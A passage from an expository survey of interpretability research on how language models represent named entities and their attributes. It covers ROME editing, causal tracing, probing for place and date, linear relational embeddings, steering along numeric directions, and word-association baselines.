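If MLPs store facts about an entity, it should be possible to rewrite one. Meng and colleagues built a method for this, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the weights of a single MLP layer. It treats the layer's output matrix $W$ as a lookup table that turns a key, here the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of the name, into a value, which the layer adds to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes the key $k_*$ by averaging over texts that end in the name. It then searches for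 a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing how it continues "The Space Needle is a". The edit is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ summarizes which keys are common in Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, so the entity's key now retrieves the new value. Dividing out $C$ keeps the change small for other keys.

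The team tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of about 22,000 false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer to the true one in essentially every case, and in 96 percent of cases when they rephrased the question. The edits rarely spread to similar entities. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also implanted the falsehood every time, but it corrupted answers about most of the similar entities. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as it had before.

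An edit works in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark. This fits the assembly view, since the model adds the edited fact while processing "Space Needle" but not while processing "Seattle".

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing results barely help predict whether an edit will succeed, so the success of these edits does not confirm that tracing finds where a model stores facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that editors usually change, yet the edits still worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 percent.

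ROME succeeds more than 96 percent of the time at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which leaves little for tracing to predict. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There the choice of layer left much more variation unexplained, but tracing still accounted for at most another 3.2 percent.

They defend tracing on the grounds that it measures something different from editing. Tracing shows where activations carry information about the answer during a run, while editing shows which weights can change the answer. Because every layer adds to the same stream, an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

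I think this reply is right, but it means that a successful edit is no longer evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer. ROME therefore gives much less support to the claim that particular middle layers hold facts about an entity. The case for enrichment and extraction still holds, since it relies on switching off parts of the model rather than on editing.

### Spelling the name back out

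The experiments so far mostly test which facts reach the last name token. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether the name itself can be recovered from the activation there. They took sentences from a standard dataset of labeled names, 87 percent of which span two or more tokens, and saved the activation at the last token of each name. Then they gave the model only this activation and a "task vector", a learned input that prompts it to write out a name. They trained one task vector per layer and did not change the model's weights.

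The best models reproduced up to 65 percent of the names exactly, and activations from the middle layers worked best. This score is a lower bound on how often the models recognized the entity, since writing "New York City" for "NYC" counted as a failure. As a control, the researchers trained new task vectors on random three-token sequences from the same data, and the best model reproduced only 9 percent of them.

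When the model could also see the original sentence, it reproduced 93 percent of the names but only 19 percent of the random sequences. It could copy from the sentence, but it still had to work out where to start, and the low score for random sequences shows that this is hard for arbitrary text.

Morand and colleagues conclude that models have specialized mechanisms for entities, but that the last token of a name does not in general store the whole name. If the sentence is available, the model can retrieve the rest from earlier tokens. Whether the last token is enough depends mainly on how often the name appears in training text, and less on the name's length.

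The control is convincing about familiar names, but less so about entities as such. Unlike "New York City", a random run of three tokens names nothing, but it is also an arbitrary slice of a sentence. A fairer comparison would include common phrases that aren't names, such as "as well as".

The 65 percent and the result of Feucht and colleagues could both hold in the same model, though they seem to conflict and the two teams studied different models. Feucht and colleagues' probes could no longer find the earlier tokens of a name at its last one. A linear probe can detect the tokens only in a fixed format, whereas Morand and colleagues let the whole network process the activation. A network can spell a name correctly from a representation of the entity even if no direction stands for the name's second token.

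The researchers also found that averaging the activations of all the name's tokens made names easier to reconstruct but made it harder to retrieve a landmark's country. Even the averaged static embeddings gave 51 percent exact matches, although they don't preserve token order and the model sometimes turned "ITALY" into "YALIT". The best vector for spelling a name therefore isn't the best one for retrieving facts about its bearer, so researchers studying entity representations have to decide which they want.

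The method also works on tokens that aren't names, an application called the Entity Lens. In the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it produced "Paris" at "Lights" in the later layers of the model Phi-2, and "Eiffel Tower" at "landmark" in the last. But the task vectors learned to produce names, so they will produce one for almost anything. For the static embedding of the word "The", the lens returned "U.S. News & World Report". Its output can therefore suggest that the model represents an entity in its activations, but confirming this requires an intervention.

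### Reaching an entity that the text never names

Two-step questions give better evidence that a model can arrive at an entity the prompt doesn't name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million interpretable features replace the MLP neurons, and traced how the features affect one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" promoted the answer, Austin. Arora and colleagues later tested Llama on much the same question.

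Then they intervened in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and turned on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Swapping in another state is stronger evidence than suppressing the original one, because the model would be unlikely to answer Sacramento unless it passed through a representation of the state. Swapping in places that aren't US states took a stronger intervention, so the later steps may work best with states. The model also used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

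Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied the same process in six open models, starting from 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They removed questions that a model could answer from only part of the prompt, then used a version of Patchscopes to look for the unnamed entity, here John Lennon, in the activation at "Imagine". They found it in 41 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the unnamed entity first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the final answer, here Yoko Ono, appeared in the activation at the end of the prompt around layer 17.

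This order may explain why models sometimes fail such questions even when they can answer each half separately. If the model identifies Lennon only in a late layer, the remaining layers may not hold the facts about his marriage. To test this, Biran and colleagues copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model a second pass through the layers between. For up to 66 percent of the failed questions, some choice of layers produced the right answer. That is an upper limit, because they used the known answer to pick the best pair of layers for each question. It is less clear that the failures involve late identification, since the unnamed entity appeared later in failed cases than in successful ones in only four of the six models.

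A model may spread information about an entity across more tokens when the text describes the entity without naming it. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small models definitions of 200 everyday objects and tested whether their activations carried the object's name. Copying the activations of the whole description into a neutral prompt made the name more likely. Copying only the activation at the end of the prompt, from a middle layer, had a weak effect. The study covered only common nouns and small models, and copying a whole description's activations is close to supplying the text itself. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that everything about an unnamed entity gathers at one token.

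### Where the two views differ

If an entity has its own neuron, silencing that neuron should remove everything the model can recall about the entity at once. If the model instead assembles the entity layer by layer, facts should come from many MLP layers, so it should be possible to change one fact without changing the rest, and no single neuron should be indispensable. The evidence supports different views in different models. Most of the candidate neurons that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B passed their ablation test, but only a minority did in the other base models they compared.

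The views can be reconciled if the cell starts the assembly. The Obama cell would recognize the name, and later MLPs would respond to its output by adding facts. This would explain how setting one neuron at a meaningless "X" could restore an answer about a famous person. The timing fits, because nearly all the cells in Qwen2.5-7B lie in layers 0 to 5, where similar models merge the fragments of a name. Yona and colleagues also interpret the early layers as a stage that settles which entity a name refers to.

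The reconciliation cannot cover every case. A transformer runs each layer once, in order, so a cell in layer 2 cannot respond to an entity that the model only identifies in layer 8. If the text refers to John Lennon as "the performer of Imagine", any early cell for Lennon has already been computed by the time the model works out who is meant. The model must represent him some other way, perhaps through later neurons or through a pattern spread over many of them. So even a complete catalog of early cells would not let an auditor detect every time a model's activations come to represent a particular politician.

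An experiment could distinguish between the accounts for entities that the text does name. Researchers could set the Obama cell at the "X" as before, but switch off the MLPs at that token in all later layers. If the model still answers questions about Obama, the cell must be writing the facts itself or just making words associated with him more likely. If it no longer answers them, the cell supplies the identity and the later layers supply the facts.

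## The view that attributes are directions in activation space

In static embeddings, subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the vector for "Spain" gives a vector close to that of "Madrid". Such sums work for some relations and fail for others. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) recounts researchers' long dispute over why.

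On the directions view, the vector that a transformer builds at the end of a name encodes attributes such as birthplace, occupation, party, date or latitude along directions shared by all entities of a kind. The same latitude direction would apply to both Honolulu and Oslo, whereas an Obama neuron would be useful only for Obama. If the view is right, a probe trained to predict latitude from the activations of some cities should work on others, and moving a city's activation along the latitude direction should make the model place the city further north.

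### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested the first prediction on six sets of names. Three contain places: about 39,600 around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 19,800 in New York City. The others contain 37,500 historical figures with their years of death, 31,300 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,400 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. The researchers ran every name through the Llama-2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the smaller Pythia models. They saved the activation at the last token and fitted a linear probe by ridge regression:

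$$\hat W = \arg\min_W\ \lVert Y - AW\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert_2^2$$

Each row of $A$ is one name's activation, and the matching row of $Y$ is its true date or its latitude and longitude. The term with $\lambda$ penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize its training names. The table gives $R^2$ on names outside the training set, using activations from 60 percent of the way through the model's layers. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average.

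| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network barely improved these scores, so the information is about as easy to read linearly as nonlinearly. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. Putting a question about the place's coordinates before its name made little difference. The model apparently adds location information to a name whether or not location is relevant to the text, which fits the enrichment that Geva and colleagues described.

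A probe can reach a high $R^2$ even if the model has no latitude direction. Suppose the model had only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could multiply each feature by the latitude of that country's center and add up the results, which would predict the same latitude for every city in a country. The $R^2$ would be high, but the latitudes would come from the probe's weights.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and then tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In Llama-2-70B, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when they left out a country, and from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from chance, when they left out a New York borough. Leaving out a century of historical figures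 made almost no difference (0.115 against 0.119).

The probes usually put a country they weren't trained on in the right direction from the others but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into degrees. They acknowledge that features for regions larger or smaller than countries could produce the same pattern. Some of the signal may also be word association.

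They also looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found several that track position or date across all the kinds of entity in a dataset. In Llama-2-7B, they set one of the date-tracking neurons to a series of fixed values while the model completed sentences dating a famous song, film and book to "19…". This changed the predicted decade for all three.

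Their ablations suggest that some of these neurons do something other than what their labels imply. When they switched off one space neuron in layer 20, the ten predictions that worsened most were all in descriptions of climate, such as the climate class of a tropical town. Climate depends on latitude, so a climate neuron's activation would also correlate with latitude.

### Newer models, and how one vector could hold so much

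In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) probed models newer than Llama-2 and Pythia, which both date from 2023, for birthplaces, occupations and similar facts. The models included Qwen3-14B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the activation at the end of a name to the vector the model uses to score the first token of the right answer. They then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how well it matched the map's output.

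Their measure, mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, averaged over five models, it was 0.69 for people outside the training set, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. On a separate benchmark drawn from Wikipedia, the right token came first 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing the most common answer.

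The same paper offers a theory of how a single vector can carry so many attributes. In a simplified one-layer transformer, the vector for a subject $s$ is a sum with one term for each of $R$ relations:

$$s \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r(s)$$

The term $a_r(s)$ stands for the subject's value under relation $r$, such as its birthplace, and has its own part of the space. A small MLP uses the relation in the prompt to select the matching term. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed grows as $R \log N$ for $N$ subjects, so doubling the number of subjects adds a fixed number of dimensions.

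They then trained small transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough when the model could learn its subject vectors, but the model needed 512 when those vectors stayed random. In another test, they froze the trained MLP, invented new random facts and wrote them into the subject vectors alone. The model answered many of the new questions without further training, so the MLP acted as a general selector and did not store the facts.

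That differs from the picture behind ROME, in which MLP weights are a lookup table of facts. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that the two can both be true, because lookups in early layers could build the sum from which later layers select. For real language models, Ravfogel and colleagues have only the probing results, which show that the information is present, but not that a selector reads it.

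### One matrix per relation

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) examines how a model computes an attribute from its representation of a name. For example, GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the activation at "Davis" in an early or middle layer, and let $o$ be the final vector at "the", from which the model picks its next token. The network computes $o$ from $s$ through a complicated function $o = F(s, c)$, where $c$ is the prompt. The paper proposes that for many relations, such as the instrument a musician plays, $F$ is close to one matrix multiplication and one addition applied to $s$.

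Any smooth function looks straight from close up. Near some subject $s_0$, the first-order approximation is

$$F(s,c) \approx F(s_0,c) + W(s - s_0) = Ws + b, \qquad b = F(s_0,c) - Ws_0$$

where $W$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that records how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. An approximation made at one musician might be useless for another, so Hernandez and colleagues average over $n = 8$ musicians, using the other seven as worked examples in each prompt:

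$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right|_{s_i,\,c_i}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[F(s_i,c_i) - \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right|_{s_i,\,c_i} s_i\right]$$

The result gets the direction of change about right but makes the change too small. They trace this to layer normalization, a step that rescales vectors inside the network, and correct it with a constant $\beta$:

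$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

A linear relational embedding (LRE) multiplies a subject's activation by $\beta W$ and adds $b$. To test one on Miles Davis, the researchers apply this map to his activation and check whether the top token is "trumpet". Rohweder and colleagues explain that if $\beta$ is too small, $b$ dominates and the map gives nearly the same answer for every subject. In GPT-J, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2.25 increased average agreement with the model from 43 to 59 percent. $W$ is not trained on correct answers, so unlike a probe, it cannot learn the task by itself.

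The map also runs backwards. Suppose the goal is to make the model give Davis the instrument of the singer Cat Stevens, the guitar. If $o = \beta Ws + b$ holds for Davis and $o' = \beta Ws' + b$ for Stevens, subtracting one from the other gives

$$\Delta s = s' - s = \frac{1}{\beta}W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

In practice, Hernandez and colleagues drop the factor $1/\beta$, which makes the edit larger, and invert only the strongest components of $W$, because inverting the weak ones would amplify their noise. When they added $\Delta s$ to the activation at "Davis", GPT-J's continuation changed from "trumpet in his band" to "guitar live with his band".

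They score each relation in two ways:

- Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE's top token matches the model's.
- Causality is the share of edits after which the model gives the intended new answer.

They tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model already got right. Slightly under half of the relations had a faithfulness above 60 percent. These are some of the results for GPT-J:

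| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country's capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Musician's instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Person's occupation | 31 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Star's constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person's father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
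| Company's CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Causality is higher than faithfulness for nearly every relation. An edit can evidently work even when the linear map approximates the model's computation poorly, much as ROME could change a fact at layers other than those identified by causal tracing.

An LRE can also recover a fact that the model's output contradicts, which an auditor who reads only the output would miss. If a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then starts the sentence a third time, GPT-J will nearly always repeat "Oslo". Hernandez and colleagues applied LREs to the last mention of the subject in about 11,900 prompts with similar planted falsehoods. The true answer was the LRE's top token 54 percent of the time and among its top three 71 percent of the time.

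### Why some relations fit a matrix badly

LREs fit worst on relations whose answers are the names of people or companies. GPT-J, a 2021 model, correctly names the CEOs of dozens of companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6 percent of the time. They suspect that such answer sets are too large for a model to encode linearly at a single layer. Rohweder and colleagues found the same pattern when they refitted the LREs on OLMo-3-7B, a 2025 model. The maps matched the model 87.5 percent of the time for a country's capital but 7.5 percent for a person's father.

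They propose that a relation fits well if its answer is already prominent in the activation at the name. They approximated OLMo's response to the neutral prompt "[name] is known for" and checked how highly it ranked the answers to specific questions, such as a country's capital. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. When the model wrote freely, it mentioned a city's country 96 percent of the time and a person's father 11 percent of the time.

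Prominence is clearly part of the answer, but the correlation was as low as 0.43 in one of the seven models. Prominence also doesn't explain the results for relations with very few possible answers. For example, the gender of a first name isn't a prominent fact about anyone, yet an LRE can predict it well because it only has to choose between two options. Merullo and colleagues found that it also matters how often the subject and object of a relation occur together in the training text.

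Some of the scores are also misleading. The standard test checks only the first token of the answer, and the names of 29 of the 69 universities in the dataset begin with "University". OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people in that relation, and the test counts this as a success whenever the correct name starts with the same word, even though the word doesn't identify a particular university. In other cases the model confuses one entity with another. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the highest-ranked token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for whistleblowing services.

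The low score for constellations may have a similar cause. Many stars in the dataset have catalog names such as "rho01 Cnc", where "Cnc" is short for Cancer. For that star, the top associations included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also refers to computer-controlled machine tools. The poor fit may therefore be due more to confusion over the name than to constellations being stored nonlinearly.

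Rohweder and colleagues also tested what each part of an LRE contributes. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they combined the offset from the capital relation with the matrix term from the largest-city relation. This hybrid named 12 of the 22 capitals, as many as the original capital LRE. The matrix term therefore seems to identify the country and the offset to specify which attribute is wanted, much like the sums with Paris and Madrid, though the sample is small and the original LRE was wrong for 10 of the countries. The offset may matter less for relations between word forms. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that for those, the matrix alone does nearly as well as the matrix and offset together.

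### Directions for numbers

Numeric attributes such as birth year and population are ordered, so their directions can be tested more strictly: the further an activation is moved along the direction, the more the model's answer should change. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, ran this test on six properties, including birth year, population and elevation. For each property, they asked Llama 2 models questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" for 1,000 well-known entities. They then looked for the directions that best predicted the number the model gave, which was not always the true one.

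In the 13-billion-parameter model, seven directions predicted birth years with an $R^2$ of 0.91. The $R^2$ was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was 0.43. Nearly all of the usable information lay in two to six dimensions out of 5,120. Gurnee and Tegmark had needed 50 to 100 dimensions because their method for reducing dimensions selected those with the most variation in the activations, rather than those whose variation correlates with the attribute.

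When Heinzerling and Inui pushed the activation for Karl Popper along one of these directions, the model's answer for his birth year rose from the correct 1902 through 1929, 1957 and 1968 to 2012. Pushing the other way lowered it to 1880. Across 100 entities, the correlation between the size of the push and the answer was 0.84 for birth year, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation, the hardest property to predict, had one of the highest correlations, at 0.88.

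The pushes also changed answers they were not meant to change. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for the others. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were closer, at 0.65 and 0.53. Some overlap is reasonable, since a man born in 1957 cannot have died in 1950. But part of what the method found may be a general direction for larger numbers. Pushing along the strongest population direction changed the model's answer for the German town of Zittau from 40,000 people to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui link the last two figures to the populations of China and the Earth, which are common in text.

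### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

If each attribute has its own directions, it should be possible to change which continent a model places Paris in without changing which language it associates with the city. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures how well different methods do this. It covers 3,552 cities and 928 Nobel laureates, along with verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each method has to find the part of the activation that holds one attribute, such as a city's continent.

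The test takes that part of the activation from a text about Tokyo and inserts it while Llama-2-7B processes "Paris is in the continent of". The model should now answer "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the Iso score is the share of other attributes that stay put. The final score is their average:

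$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso})$$

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS searches for a subspace by trying swaps and adjusting the subspace until the swaps have the intended effect. The multi-task version also penalizes swaps that disturb other attributes. It performed best of the eight approaches compared, using a subspace of about 4 percent of the dimensions.

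These scores look better than they are, because a swap that did nothing would average about 50, with about 0 on Cause and 100 on Iso. The sparse autoencoder scored slightly below that average, and the best method scored only about 60 on entities it had not trained on. Huang and colleagues tested only Llama-2-7B and recommend repeating the benchmark for any new model.

A perfect score for separating attributes may be neither possible nor desirable. No supervised method could separate a city's country from its language, and perhaps none should, since if Paris were in Japan its people would presumably speak Japanese. Latitude and longitude were just as hard to separate, although neither implies the other. Probes can decode them separately, but the model may store a location as one thing and change both when either changes. Language and continent, however, were separable. Separation also improved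 with depth, with the Iso score for a city's country rising from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

### Attributes that need more than one dimension

Calling an attribute "a direction" is often a simplification. In the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, the instrument a person plays has only six possible values, but their best edits used 198 components of $W$. Longitude can't lie along a single line, because two nearby islands on either side of the 180th meridian have longitudes at opposite ends of the scale. A faithful representation has to close into a loop, as the one for days of the week does.

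A model may represent dates along a curve even though dates do not repeat in a cycle. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reanalyzed the Gurnee and Tegmark data on Llama-2-7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books. Its method looks for several functions of the year, each readable by a linear probe, rather than one direction along which the year increases steadily. Together, these functions trace a curve through activation space, with each year at its own point. The same method produced a curved surface for places in the United States. Gurnee and Tegmark had guessed at something similar, proposing that a model has reference points at several scales and represents each place as a mixture of the nearest ones.

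A linear probe can still work well when an attribute's values lie along a curve, as long as the curve runs mostly in one direction. Steering is more likely to fail, because a long push in a straight line leaves the curve and reaches activations that no real entity produces. This could be one reason why a moderate push along the main birth-year direction made Llama 2 give Karl Popper's year of birth as 1619, while a harder push the same way moved the answer back up to 1888.

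## The view that the decoded attributes are word associations

A linear probe can predict Kyoto's latitude and longitude using only a language model's activations. On the skeptical view, the probe succeeds because the model has learned which words occur together, not because it has a map. Texts that mention Kyoto also tend to mention temples, yen, Osaka and Japan, and a network trained to predict words will give similar vectors to names that appear with similar words. The probe then learns from its training labels that names with such vectors lie near 35° north and 136° east, so the geography comes from the labels. The argument also covers dates, because writers use different words to describe a medieval bishop and a Victorian engineer.

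Skeptics accept Gurnee and Tegmark's scores and dispute what they mean.

### What a control task rules out

One worry about probes is that they may do the work themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe on these meaningless labels. A probe can learn them only by memorizing words one by one. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

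$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's slightly better score on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn arbitrary labels almost as well. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

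Control tasks are less informative about names. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can beat chance on random labels only for words it saw in training. Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on new names, so a probe trained on random coordinates would fail whatever the vectors encode. Heinzerling and Inui's controls with shuffled labels found no directions that predicted birth years or the other numeric attributes. Such results show that the probe did not memorize its answers, but they don't rule out word associations, because a link between Kyoto and Osaka is in the vector itself, where any probe can use it.

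*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property. But word associations can also produce high selectivity. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to tell whether two countries share a border. The probe on Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings, had a selectivity of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for the probe on GPT-2.

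Random labels may also fail to isolate the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74 percent on random part-of-speech labels even though other tests suggested it was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot carry information about random labels. A representation that identifies the word carries some of this information, because the labels depend only on the word.

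*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which studies activations at successive steps of a model's reasoning, uses a stricter control. It shuffles the true labels only among activations at the same step, so the control probe can still learn whatever the step alone predicts about the labels. The equivalent for places would be to shuffle coordinates among cities in the same country. A probe that outperformed this control would have to be using information more specific than the country.

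### Word vectors as a baseline

A more direct test is to apply the same probe to vectors that contain only word associations. Liétard and colleagues did this for 3,527 cities. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec vectors reduced the error in predicted location by 67 percent relative to shuffled labels. The reduction was 59 percent for the best of the five language models and 42 percent for GPT-2. All the predictions were poor, typically off by thousands of kilometers. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that the language models contained so little geographic information because they were small. The largest had 345 million parameters.

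Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures, using the same training and test names. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, taken from three standard sets of static embeddings (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText). The averages ignore word order, and each has only 300 dimensions.

The probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the Llama-2 probes, and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death, compared with 0.79 to 0.84. So word associations account for more than half of the Llama-2 probes' score, but the Llama-2 probes still score clearly higher.

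Averaging the vectors of the words in a name does not identify which person or place the name refers to. For "Paris Hilton", the average mixes a city with a hotel chain. To avoid this problem, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The next table covers only the test names that have such a vector.

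| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, km | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

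On year of death, the entity vectors do about as well as Llama-2-7B. On coordinates, they match Pythia-2.8B by $R^2$, but Pythia's typical error is half as large. Because $R^2$ is based on squared errors, a few very large errors can lower it a lot. Pythia probably makes such errors when it mistakes one place for another, which cannot happen with an entity vector.

The entity vectors have two advantages over a transformer, because each vector is already matched to an entity, while a transformer has to identify the entity from its name, and because the vectors come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the place names. Barenholtz therefore uses them to show that fixed associations can support this much decoding, not as a fair comparison with transformers.

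He also looked for words whose similarity to place names correlated with the places' locations. Names of eastern places had GloVe vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and names of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Southern places were closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". Similarity to a single word had a correlation of up to 0.45 with latitude or longitude.

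Researchers still offer decoding as evidence of grounded knowledge without this baseline. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) averaged the vectors of some early texts and, separately, some late ones, drew an axis between the two averages, and ranked other texts along it. Their corpora included State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. As a control, they picked the starting texts at random. This guards against noise, but the speeches could still line up by date because each one uses the vocabulary of its year.

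### How associations can form a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics would contain geography at all. They start from the assumption that how often two place names occur together, beyond what their separate frequencies predict, depends only on the distance between the places:

$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\;\tilde C\big(\mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j)\big)$$

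Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ near each other in text, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their overall frequencies, $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two locations, and $\tilde C$ is some function of distance. Static embeddings in effect compress the table of these co-occurrences. Karkada and colleagues prove that when the assumption holds for evenly spaced words, the main components of the vectors are waves across the map, and the longest waves are the strongest. The longest might rise steadily from one coast to the other. A linear probe can approximate latitude or longitude by adding several waves together, and its error shrinks as it uses more of them.

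The theory covers static embeddings, but its predictions carried over to language models. The strongest components for the 48 contiguous US states formed similar slowly varying patterns in static embeddings and in a language model's activations. The months still formed a circle in the right order after the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the Wikipedia statistics, because the months' co-occurrences with other words also reflect the time of year. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August".

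This result supports the skeptics' view because it shows that maps and timelines can arise without computation over context. But it weakens the claim that all the geography comes from the researchers' labels. If nearby places occur together more often than distant ones, their vectors are already arranged roughly like the map before anyone trains a probe.

### Sorting by country and century

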